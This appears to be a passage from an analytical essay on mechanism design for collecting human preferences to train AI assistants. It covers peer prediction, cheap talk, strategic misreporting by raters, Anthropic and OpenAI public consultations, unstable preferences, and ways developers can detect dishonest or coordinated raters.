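Honesty is usually only one of the stable outcomes under peer prediction. *Theorist Toolbox* notes that outcomes in which nobody reveals anything can pay at least as well. Correlated agreement removes the reward for always giving the same answer, but raters can still coordinate by basing their answers on something that varies from pair to pair.

Suppose all raters pick the longer reply, and that reply is also the more cautious one in half of the pairs. They agree on every shared pair and on half the unrelated ones, so each scores 0.50, compared with 0.18 for honest rating. A single post on a forum for raters would be enough to arrange this. Once most raters follow the rule, anyone who reads carefully will earn less than those who follow it.

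Test questions can discourage raters from always picking the longer reply if the developer includes pairs in which the longer reply is clearly worse. The developer would need similar pairs for any other shortcut it suspects, such as picking the reply with more headings. Repeating questions won't help, because raters who follow a shortcut will answer consistently.

### Raters who also care about the outcome

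A payment for honesty can outweigh a rater's stake in the result if it is large enough. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' counterexamples, a rater gained 1/4 by pretending to dislike warmth. To prevent that lie, the developer would have to pay extra for honest answers. That extra pay would have to be worth more than 1/4 to the rater, and the developer doesn't know how much money that is.

Suppose a developer pays $1 per point of correlated agreement, and a rater compares 1,000 pairs. With the original numbers, an honest rater earns $180 on average. A rater who always picks B, to make the assistant less cautious, earns nothing on average. But a rater who cares about only one political topic may misreport on that topic alone. If they pick B on 50 of those pairs where their honest answer is A, they lose 30 cents a pair, or $15 in total, which an interest group could easily reimburse.

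A group that always picks B can even give every other rater a financial reason to pick B, including those with no stake in the result. This happens if the group makes up more than a fifth of the raters on that topic and the unrelated pairs come from other topics. The developer can prevent it by taking the unrelated pairs from the same topic, because the group's extra votes for B then also raise the chance agreement that the score subtracts.

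Weighting people by past accuracy has a similar weakness. A driver could build up a large weight with honest traffic reports, then send a few false ones to keep cars off their own street. Hao and Duan's proof doesn't cover this, because it assumes workers care only about their weight, not about what the platform does with their answers.

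## Asking people to state their values

Strategyproof rules and well-designed payments give people a reason to answer honestly. A developer usually uses neither when it surveys the public about an assistant's values or invites comments on its written principles. Economists call such answers cheap talk, because people can give any answer without penalty, nobody can check it, and the developer decides afterwards what to do about it.

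### What a listener can believe

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who has information a decision-maker needs but wants a slightly different decision. Suppose a patients' association knows how cautious an assistant should be about a certain drug, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the developer considers every level equally likely. The developer wants to match the right level. The association wants a setting 0.1 higher than that, perhaps because it hears mostly from patients who had bad reactions. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the chosen setting and the one it wants.

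The developer can't trust an exact number from the association. If the developer took the number at face value, the association would say 0.6 when the right level was 0.5. If the developer learned to subtract 0.1, the association would say 0.7, and so on.

A vaguer statement can be credible. Suppose the association says only "low" or "high", and the developer takes these to mean below and above 0.3. The developer's best settings are then the midpoints of the two ranges, 0.15 and 0.65. When the right level is exactly 0.3, the association wants 0.4, which is equally far from both settings. It prefers the lower setting when the right level is below 0.3 and the higher one when it is above, so it never gains by lying. A dividing line at 0.5 wouldn't work, because the settings would be 0.25 and 0.75. If the right level were 0.45, the association would want 0.55, which is closer to 0.75, so it would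 falsely say "high".

Dean (2017), in *Cheap Talk*, derives the general pattern. When the speaker wants too high a setting, each range has to be longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With a bias of 0.1, two ranges of 0.3 and 0.7 fill the scale. Three would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, which doesn't fit. In general, p different messages can be credible only if

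2 × bias × p × (p − 1) < 1

A bias of 0.05 allows three messages, and a bias of 0.01 allows seven. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the speaker can't convey anything.

Even two messages cut the developer's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. But the developer might also ignore the association, which would then have no reason to tell the truth. Real speakers may be more honest than those in the model. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* reports an experiment in which speakers' messages were more informative, and listeners relied on them more, than the theory predicts.

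### When many people answer

People who share an outcome have a reason to exaggerate even if none of them has a bias like the association's. *Communication for Public Goods* (Kawamura, 2008) models a decision-maker who wants the best outcome for the whole group and so adopts its best estimate of the average ideal. A lone respondent can tell the truth, but when there are two or more, each person's answer gets only part of the weight, so people exaggerate to make up for it, as the three people with different caution settings did. In this model, though, the decision-maker knows they exaggerate and interprets their answers accordingly.

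Kawamura analyzes a questionnaire with five options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The table shows the formulas' results for a caution scale from 0 to 10, assuming people's ideals are spread evenly along it.

| Number of respondents | Share who pick a "strongly" option | Average ideal of those who "strongly disagree" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1.0 |
| 2 | 83% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 97% | 2.4 |

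If the only options were yes and no, the average ideal of those who said no would be 2.5. So with ten respondents, "strongly disagree" already means little more than "no". People can't exaggerate their answers to a yes-or-no question, and Kawamura shows that these answers stay credible however many people respond, even when nobody knows in advance how opinion is distributed.

This loss of detail comes partly from the decision-maker's freedom to decide later. A developer that promised in advance to adopt the median could get honest numbers from people with single-peaked preferences. Smaller promises can help too. *Referenda and Commitment* finds that letting the public block or authorise just one policy is enough to reveal what people know. But its baseline model assumes that everyone would agree if they had all the facts, which is often untrue in disputes about values.

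A yes-or-no question also doesn't stop people from slanting their answers. In Morgan and Stocken's *Information Aggregation in Polls* (2008), each respondent knows something relevant to a policy, but they disagree about what policy should follow. Everyone can be honest in a small poll, because one false answer might push the policy too far even for the person who gave it. In a large poll, only centrists answer truthfully. A pollster who ignores this gets a biased estimate and the wrong margin of error. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani explain in *A Brief Survey on Rational Choice Models of Polling* (2008) that as the poll grows, the share of honest centrists shrinks towards zero, but their number keeps rising. A policymaker who corrects for the slant can therefore still learn the truth, unless their views are far from the public's.

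Cheap talk describes a consultation well when people disagree about the result, think their answers might affect it, and know that the developer has promised nothing. It fits when respondents supply evidence of what the community prefers, which is one of the jobs Coyne distinguishes. It fits less well when they act as the public's representatives, because Coyne compares them to a small legislature whose decisions bind the developer to some extent. If respondents assume that nobody will read their answers, they have no reason to lie, but they also have little reason to think carefully about what they say.

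### How developers have consulted the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) describes the sample as roughly representative in age, gender, income and geography. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to vote on existing rules or add their own. Polis groups people who vote alike, so organisers can look for rules with support in every group. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting constitution. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public agreed with the company's own constitution in some areas and not in others. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues' *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) presents the exercise as a response to a growing view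 that developers shouldn't decide alone how models behave.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, about concrete replies instead of rules. Each participant reviewed five to 20 prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, ranked four replies to each prompt, and explained their choices. A reasoning model also ranked the replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and its rankings matched theirs about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

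OpenAI tried two methods of turning these disagreements into proposals. In one, a model drafted changes to the Spec and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher inferred that people would want the assistant to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. The company then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

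OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the public feedback methods in which the company is investing.

### Who could game a consultation

Suppose an organised group that makes up 1 per cent of the public opposes a proposed rule, while the rest of the public supports it by 60 to 40. In an open online vote with 1,000 other participants, 201 members of the group would be enough to defeat the rule. A random sample of 1,000 people would include only about ten members, so recruiting participants, as both companies did, is a strong defence against flooding.

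But people can decline an invitation. If members of the group are 20 times as likely as others to accept, they will make up about 17 per cent of the sample, and the rule will lose by roughly 501 votes to 499. Balancing the sample by age, gender, income and geography won't correct this if the group's members resemble everyone else in those respects.

Letting participants add rules gives them another way to influence the result. Someone could propose that a chatbot "protect children by refusing all questions about drugs" and collect votes from people who care only about protecting children. Moderators can split or delete such statements, but that gives the moderators more influence. Adopting only rules that every opinion group supports would stop one faction from imposing its preferred rules, but a faction large enough to count as its own group could veto rules that most people want.

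OpenAI's participants couldn't choose the prompts, which kept them from proposing slanted ones but gave the company control over the topics. OpenAI acknowledges that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback. A participant could still strategically rank a reply last, or write an explanation designed to support some general rule. Internal review would probably catch an obviously insincere demand, but it also lets the company reject a sincere one. OpenAI released the data, so outsiders can look for suspicious patterns. The limitations it lists include the small sample, the English-reading requirement and the automated steps, but not strategic answers.

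### Answers with no settled preference behind them

All the methods so far assume that people know what they want. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many don't. It draws on survey research going back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse found that people's answers to political questions often had little relation to their earlier answers to the same questions.

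Developers can test whether a person gives similar answers when a question is repeated later, reworded without changing its meaning, or shown with its options in a different order, and when related questions touch on the same value. These tests can't detect people who consistently interpret a question differently from everyone else. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass them all, even if the developer meant "comforting".

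Ghafouri and colleagues applied the first test to PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave identical replies to the same prompt scores that differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, and they sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Likely cause | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| The person had no preference | A routine reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
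| The person made up a preference on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Something went wrong with the task | A reply that just repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| The person had a real but unsettled view | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

These cases don't show how common each cause is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also relied on their own judgment to sort the cases. They put a case in the first row when they couldn't think of any preference a person might have about the reply, so greetings were bound to end up there. None of the 18 cases involving opinions, values or creative tasks went in that row. For value questions, the evidence points more to people making up preferences as they answer than to their having no view.

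In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a similar request about suppressing its automatic shutdown.

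However, the reactor prompts may not be quite equivalent. The first got an average rating of 80 and the second 65, which suggests that many people saw a real difference. In the other two pairs the averages were almost identical, so swings in individual ratings there are better evidence that people's judgments are unstable.

### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also split the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. The more consistent half rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average. If inconsistency were just random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages.

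The paper reports that removing the inconsistent annotators flips the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. But in the appendix's simulations, which drew five annotators per prompt, the verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11 per cent) when only consistent annotators took part, and for 11 prompts when only inconsistent ones did. The published figure is close to the sum of these two counts, so removing the inconsistent annotators probably flips about one verdict in nine.

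Even that rate may not apply to ordinary data, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64 per cent of their prompts to fall near the middle of the harm scale, where a small shift in ratings is most likely to change the verdict.

A bigger problem is how this part of the study measures inconsistency. It divides how much a person's ratings vary within a theme, such as privacy, by how much they vary across random sets of prompts. It doesn't compare answers to the same question. Suppose one annotator reacts mainly to the topic and rates every privacy prompt about 70, while another reads the details and rates a mild one 10 and a serious one 90. By this measure, the second annotator would be inconsistent. Removing such people might make the labels stricter without making them more accurate. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether this kind of filtering improves reward models.

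### Why incentives can't supply a missing preference

A strategyproof mechanism only makes it safe to report a true preference. Someone who has none can pick either option without lying.

Suppose 30 per cent of people prefer rule A, 40 per cent prefer rule B, and 30 per cent have no view and pick whichever rule comes first. A majority vote between two options is strategyproof, and nobody misreports, but whichever rule comes first still wins, A by 60 to 40 or B by 70 to 30. Randomizing the order for each person makes B win by 55 to 45, which is the correct result but understates B's lead among people with a view.

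Paying people doesn't solve this either. A payment for matching other people's answers rewards guessing their opinions well, and a payment for consistency rewards remembering your previous answer. Paying people to spend longer on a question may lead them to form a preference, but that preference will depend on what the developer shows them while they think.

A "no opinion" option would let the undecided 30 per cent say so. But people who know less about a subject are more likely to choose that option, and they tend to have lower incomes or belong to minorities. Leaving them out would bias the results towards everyone else. If their uncertain answers err in different directions, the errors partly cancel out in a large sample, and including those answers may give a better picture of what the public wants.

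### Answers meant to look good

Some people have a clear preference but don't want to admit it. Suppose a survey asks whether an assistant should tell adults how to take illegal drugs more safely. Some people who believe it should will say no because they worry about what the interviewer might think. Asking people to explain their answers, as OpenAI did, could add to the pressure to choose a position that is easy to defend.

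Randomised response, which the statistician Stanley Warner introduced in 1965, gives people an excuse for an embarrassing answer. In a common version, each respondent secretly rolls a die. They say yes if it shows 1, say no if it shows 6, and otherwise answer honestly. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is sincere, but the surveyor can still work out the total:

share who say yes = 1/6 + (2/3) × share who really mean yes

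If 40 per cent of respondents say yes, the true answer is yes for about 35 per cent of all respondents. The added randomness makes this estimate less precise, so in this example the survey needs about 2.4 times as many people to match the precision of one with honest direct answers. The protection is also incomplete, because saying yes raises the chance that a person's true answer is yes from 35 to 73 per cent.

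Randomised response doesn't stop people who want to influence the result, and it lets them exaggerate. Because the formula corrects for the die, someone who ignores it and always says yes counts as 1.25 people on average, instead of one as in a plain yes-or-no question. Nervous people who refuse to say yes when they roll a 1 make the estimate too low.

A list experiment doesn't require a die. Half the respondents see four ordinary statements, and the other half see those four plus a sensitive one. Everyone reports only how many statements they agree with. If the averages are 2.10 and 2.45, about 35 per cent agree with the sensitive statement. Payment schemes such as Bayesian truth serum could also help, but only if people care more about the money than about their image.

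A respectable answer may be sincere, since people who want blunt information themselves may want an assistant to be gentler with strangers. If support for blunt answers rises when people can answer secretly, some of them were probably protecting their image. If it doesn't, the developer has less reason to distrust the public answers.

### Discussing values instead of collecting them

If people form their values partly while answering, a developer may do better to help them think than to record their first reaction. *What is Public Consultation?* describes surveys that give respondents key information and a wide range of arguments before asking for their views, so that they face the issue roughly as a policymaker would. Policymakers and advocates on different sides propose and approve the material. OpenAI saw a similar need in its exercise, where people judged replies without weighing competing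 principles and could, for example, approve of erotica without considering children's safety.

On this view, changing your answer after hearing a good argument is a success. Strategyproofness can't account for such a change because its definition takes each person's preferences as fixed. Discussion could also reveal that two people who seemed to disagree were interpreting "helpful" differently, which no consistency test would show.

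But discussion gives people more ways to manipulate each other. *Communication and Voting* (Doraszelski, Gerardi and Squintani, 2004) studies groups that talk before voting. When members want different things, each has a reason to share what they know, so that the group makes a better decision, but also a reason to slant it towards their own side. A dishonest speaker in a group of ten might change several votes, rather than only their own as in a secret ballot.

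Organised interests also have an advantage before the discussion starts. If advocates approve the briefing material, someone has to decide who counts as an advocate, and drug companies are easier to find and invite than patients who have never met each other. A developer that relies on volunteers for long discussions will hear most from people with spare time or a cause to promote.

Recruiting participants at random and ending with a secret ballot would limit these risks while keeping the discussion. A developer could also assign people to groups at random, take a private vote before and after the discussion, and compare groups that included campaigners with those that didn't. A shift in opinion only in the groups with campaigners would suggest organised pressure, although a good argument that only the campaigners knew would produce the same result.

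## Last step: check whether people told the truth

A strategyproof mechanism makes honesty each respondent's best choice, but respondents may not realize this. In several studies, about a fifth of participants misreported their preferences, so developers who use such a mechanism still need to check whether people answered honestly.

### People who misreport when honesty is best

Much of the evidence comes from matching systems, which use rankings from both sides to assign applicants to places. American medical graduates get hospital training posts through a version of deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to their first choice. Each hospital provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best and rejects the others, who then apply to the next hospital on their lists. That hospital considers them on equal terms with the applicants it has already kept. Listing a competitive hospital first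 therefore doesn't hurt an applicant's chances elsewhere, and an honest ranking is the best strategy.

In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) asked 1,714 students from 25 medical schools to rank five imaginary hospitals, soon after the students had submitted their real lists to this system. Each student then received a gift card worth $50, $25, $15, $10 or $7.50, depending on which hospital accepted them in a simulated match. Students only had to list the hospitals in order of value, but 23.3 per cent did not. Most of these students put the hospitals in the wrong order, and others left some out.

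The students who misreported earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the rest. Misreporting doesn't explain the whole gap, because the researchers gave each student a random test score, and students with low scores both misreported more often and had worse chances. Distrust of the organiser explains little of the misreporting, since 97.3 per cent of students trusted it to run the real match honestly.

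In the real match, nobody can observe what applicants truly want. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *“Strategic” Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, avoided this problem by using data from Israeli psychology programmes, where applicants could rank some places twice, once with a scholarship and once without. The scholarships were prestigious and came with no conditions, so almost anyone who wanted the place should have preferred it with the money. Yet 137 of the 704 relevant lists (19.5 per cent) put the unfunded version first or left the funded one out. The organisers had told applicants repeatedly that a false ranking could only hurt them.

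Among 289 lists that included several such programmes, 24 ranked funding above no funding at one programme and below it at another. This is harder to explain as a sincere preference than simply not wanting a scholarship, which may have been true of a few applicants. Applicants most often said that they thought their chances were slim or were trying to improve them.

Mistakes like these often have no consequences, so people may never learn from them. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) cites an estimate by Shorrer and Sóvágó that only 12 to 19 per cent of obvious misreports cost the applicant anything, with an average loss of $3,000 to $3,500 among those that did.

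### When explaining the incentives makes things worse

Better explanations can backfire. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied a payment rule that gives people a better chance of winning $8 the more accurate their reported probability is. Participants were told the probability that a computer had picked a red urn instead of a blue one and asked to report it back, so the researchers knew the honest answer. The table shows how the rule works when that probability is 80 per cent.

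| Report | Chance of winning if the urn is red | Chance of winning if it is blue | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

All participants heard that an accurate report would maximise their chance of winning. One group also saw the winning chances for every possible report, and 41.5 per cent of its reports were false. In a group of 60 that didn't see those numbers, 21.7 per cent were false. A third group learned its winning chances gradually, through feedback after each round, and its share of false reports rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

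People who saw the numbers gave reports closer to 50 per cent, probably because reporting 70 per cent costs them almost nothing and protects them if the urn turns out to be blue. This shift can change a study's conclusions. When Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on competition, men were more confident than women when participants didn't see the numbers, but the gap disappeared when they did.

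Raters paid by a scoring rule might do best if they are simply told that honesty pays most and shown the formula only if they ask. Only one of the 60 people in the group without numbers asked for it. A developer could also consider dropping the rule. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon in which such methods didn't always produce better data than simple unpaid questions.

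### Mechanisms whose safety is obvious

Some strategyproof mechanisms are easier to trust than others. In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Shengwu Li (2017) calls a mechanism obviously strategyproof if, at any point where a person could first depart from honesty, the best possible result of lying is no better than the worst possible result of being honest.

A sealed second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, is strategyproof but fails this test. Suppose an object is worth $10 to you. If you bid $10 you might get nothing, and if you bid $11 you might win it for $2. To see that bidding $11 is never better, you have to compare the two bids separately for each possible set of rival bids.

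In an ascending auction, the price rises until only one bidder remains. Suppose the item is worth $10 to you. At $8, staying in until $10 might get you the item for less than it's worth to you, and you can't lose money. Once the price passes $10, staying in can't leave you better off than quitting. You can therefore decide when to quit without thinking about the other bidders.

Li compared sealed and ascending auctions with 144 students in groups of four. If everyone bids honestly, the second-highest bid equals the second-highest value. Over the first five rounds, the two differed by an average of $8.04 in sealed auctions and $3.19 in ascending ones. Over the next five, the average differences were $4.99 and $1.77.

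He also had students choose among cash prizes in order of priority. When they submitted ranked lists in advance, 36 per cent of games ended differently than they would have with honest lists. When they picked a prize on their turn, only 7 per cent did. Hospital matching can't always gain from such a redesign, because Ashlagi and Gonczarowski (2015) showed in *Stable Matching Mechanisms are Not Obviously Strategy-Proof* that no version of it is obviously strategyproof in general.

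### What respondents to an AI system could see

A random dictatorship passes Li's test if the developer draws the respondent first and then asks what they want. If the developer asks everyone first, an honest respondent might get an outcome they hate, while a liar might get their favourite because of someone else's ranking. But drawing first means the developer learns only one person's preferences, and anyone who wants to bribe or pressure the decider knows whom to approach.

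*Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (Bade and Gonczarowski, 2016) proves that the median fails the test however the developer runs it. Suppose the first person to answer in the caution example has an ideal of 4. If they answer honestly, the other two might both say 10, and the median would be 10. If they say 5 instead, the other two might both say 4, and the median would be 4, the first person's ideal.

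Taking the lowest report instead does pass. The developer can start at 0 and raise the setting until somebody says stop, much like an ascending auction. Bade and Gonczarowski also describe "dictatorships with safeguards against extremism". In these, one person chooses freely within a central range, say 3 to 7, but needs approval from more people the further outside that range they want to go.

VCG payments have the same problem. In the earlier example, group 1 might report honestly and get policy Z, which is worth nothing to it, or it might exaggerate and get X for free because the other groups also wanted X. Bade and Gonczarowski prove that no auction of more than one good can pass the test if it maximises total value and charges losers nothing.

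People may still understand a method that fails the test. A majority vote between two replies fails it, because you could vote for your favourite and lose, or vote against it and see it win anyway. But most voters presumably realise that voting against their favourite can't help. The menu descriptions that Gonczarowski and colleagues suggest may make other methods easier to understand. *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (2024) reports an experiment that compares one with the traditional description of deferred acceptance. For the median, a developer could write: "The other answers set a range, and you get the point in that range closest to your answer."

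It's much harder to write such a sentence for Kleine Buening and colleagues' median of estimated weights. Raters never see a weight, so they would have to trust every step of the calculation and the assumption that the features fill a box. The method is also only approximately strategyproof, so the developer can't truthfully promise that lying never helps. The developer could say that the possible gain is small, but the constants in the theorem's bound would make it hard to give a particular rater a figure.

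### Repeat some questions and plant others

The cheapest check is to repeat some questions. This catches random clicking but not consistent lying, and it can wrongly flag people who have good reasons to change their minds. In *Misunderstanding the Match*, Schnapp, Ulrich and colleagues (2020) gave medical students hypothetical scenarios, some of which weren't supposed to affect their true preferences. In their *Response to “Misunderstanding the Match”* (2021), they agreed that adjusting a ranking after a hospital shows strong interest isn't necessarily irrational.

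To catch consistent liars, a developer can plant comparisons where the honest answer is nearly certain but a rater could benefit from lying. The Israeli scholarships worked this way by accident. In the earlier Borda example, a supporter of reply b buried its rival a below reply d, which everyone thought was the worst. To detect this, the developer could take good replies from both sides of a dispute and pair each with a plainly useless reply. A rater who chooses the useless reply only when the good one comes from the side they oppose is probably burying the good one.

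This check misses raters who exaggerate only when comparing good replies. It also wrongly flags people who find the other side's reply so offensive that they honestly prefer a useless one.

### Compare answers with and without a stake

A developer can also run the earlier experiment, which compared labels for training with labels for evaluation, on each rater separately. The developer truthfully tells the rater that 50 of their comparisons will train the model and another 50, chosen at random, won't. If the rater picks the more cautious reply in 60 per cent of the pairs that won't train the model and 80 per cent of those that will, they may be exaggerating.

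But they may also have stopped reading when nothing depended on their answers. A rater who honestly prefers the cautious reply 80 per cent of the time would choose it in only 60 per cent of the pairs that don't count if they clicked at random on two thirds of them. Planted questions and response times can help separate the two explanations. Raters may also answer differently because they are describing how an AI ought to behave. Some of the people who rejected unfair offers in Treiman and colleagues' experiments may have been doing this.

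The comparison misses people who lie to look good or who don't believe the developer. It works better for groups than for individuals. If the developer tests 1,000 honest raters separately at the 5 per cent significance level, about 50 will fail by chance.

### Vary what respondents know

Danz and colleagues' experiment suggests another check. The developer tells all raters that honesty is in their interest, and also tells a random half the rule for combining their answers. If that half answers differently, knowing the rule affects what people report. The developer has to tell both groups the truth, because raters talk to each other and many come back for more work.

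The developer doesn't know what either group really prefers, so it can't tell which was more honest. It can find out in a trial run by assigning people preferences, as Rees-Jones and Skowronek did. For example, it could offer each participant $10 minus $1 for every point between the final caution setting and 4, then ask each for a number and use the median as the setting. Anyone who reports a number other than 4 has misreported.

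A trial like this shows whether people understand the mechanism, but it misses motives that small payments can't reproduce, such as political loyalty. In a test with real preferences, the groups can differ even if everyone answers honestly, because explaining how the system weighs everyone's answers may lead people to think more about others and change their view.

### Look for extreme or coordinated answers

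The developer can also search the data for raters who mark every preference as strong, or whose fitted weights are far from everyone else's. This catches crude exaggeration, but it also flags careful, decisive people, because consistent choices count as strong preferences in the Bradley-Terry model.

Subtle lies are much harder to detect. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example, the rater who pretended to dislike warmth could change the outcome by picking reply b about 63 per cent of the time instead of 56. A developer would need about 390 of the rater's answers to such comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this, and would already have to know the rater's honest rate.

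Raters who coordinate agree with each other more often than honest raters do. Suppose honest raters agree on 70 per cent of the comparisons they both judge. The chance that two of them agree on all 20 of 20 shared comparisons is less than one in a thousand. But 1,000 raters form 499,500 pairs, so about 400 pairs would do so by luck. With 50 shared comparisons, the expected number of perfect matches falls to about 0.01. A group can avoid detection if its members deliberately disagree about things they don't care about.

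A sincere minority looks much like a coordinated group, because in both cases the members agree with each other and disagree with everyone else. Accounts that all appeared on the same day, explanations with identical wording, or unusual agreement on a single disputed topic suggest coordination. Even then, the answers may be honest. For example, a patients' association may have sent its members a link without telling them what to say.

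### Retrain without one group

The developer can measure how much a group matters by retraining the model without that group's answers. VCG payments require the same calculation. The table shows the results for two versions of the Borda example. The developer removes 501 of b's supporters in both, but those supporters bury a in the first version, while everyone is honest in the second.

| Raters who prefer a | Raters who prefer b | Result with everyone | Result without the 501 | Change per person removed |
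|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,000, of whom 501 bury a | b wins by 2 points | a wins by 1,501 | 3 points |
| 2,400 | 2,600, all honest | b wins by 200 points | a wins by 301 | 1 point |

Removing the group reverses the result in both cases, so a group's large influence doesn't prove that it was dishonest. The change per person is more informative, because each person who buries reply a moves the lead three times as far as an honest supporter of reply b. But someone who sincerely thinks reply a is the worst of the four would move it just as far.

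With a real model, the developer should also remove random groups of the same size, to see how much the model changes when any group that size is removed. The check misses liars who are scattered across the groups being tested. If two groups tell the same lie, removing either one may change little, because the other group's data still has the same effect. False alarms are likely when a group supplies most of the data on a topic, because removing it will change the answers a lot even if its members were honest. The five nurses were such a group for drug doses.

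### What to do about suspicious answers

A check for lying may flag mostly honest people. Suppose 20 of 1,000 raters are lying, and a check catches 16 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the honest ones. It then flags 65 people, of whom 49, or about three quarters, are honest.

Asking people directly won't settle whether they told the truth. In Hassidim and colleagues' survey, only 29 of the 53 applicants who had obviously misreported admitted it. In Danz and colleagues' study, 70 per cent of the group that saw the chances of winning said they had always given their most accurate guess, although 85 per cent had given a false report at least once.

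Deleting every flagged answer could exclude the views of a sincere minority, and Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that RLHF can already give minority groups too little weight. A developer could instead recruit new people at random from the same community and have them judge the disputed pairs, counting only some of their answers towards training. If the new raters answer similarly whether or not their answers count, the flagged raters were probably sincere. If they don't, the developer has better grounds for leaving out the suspicious answers.
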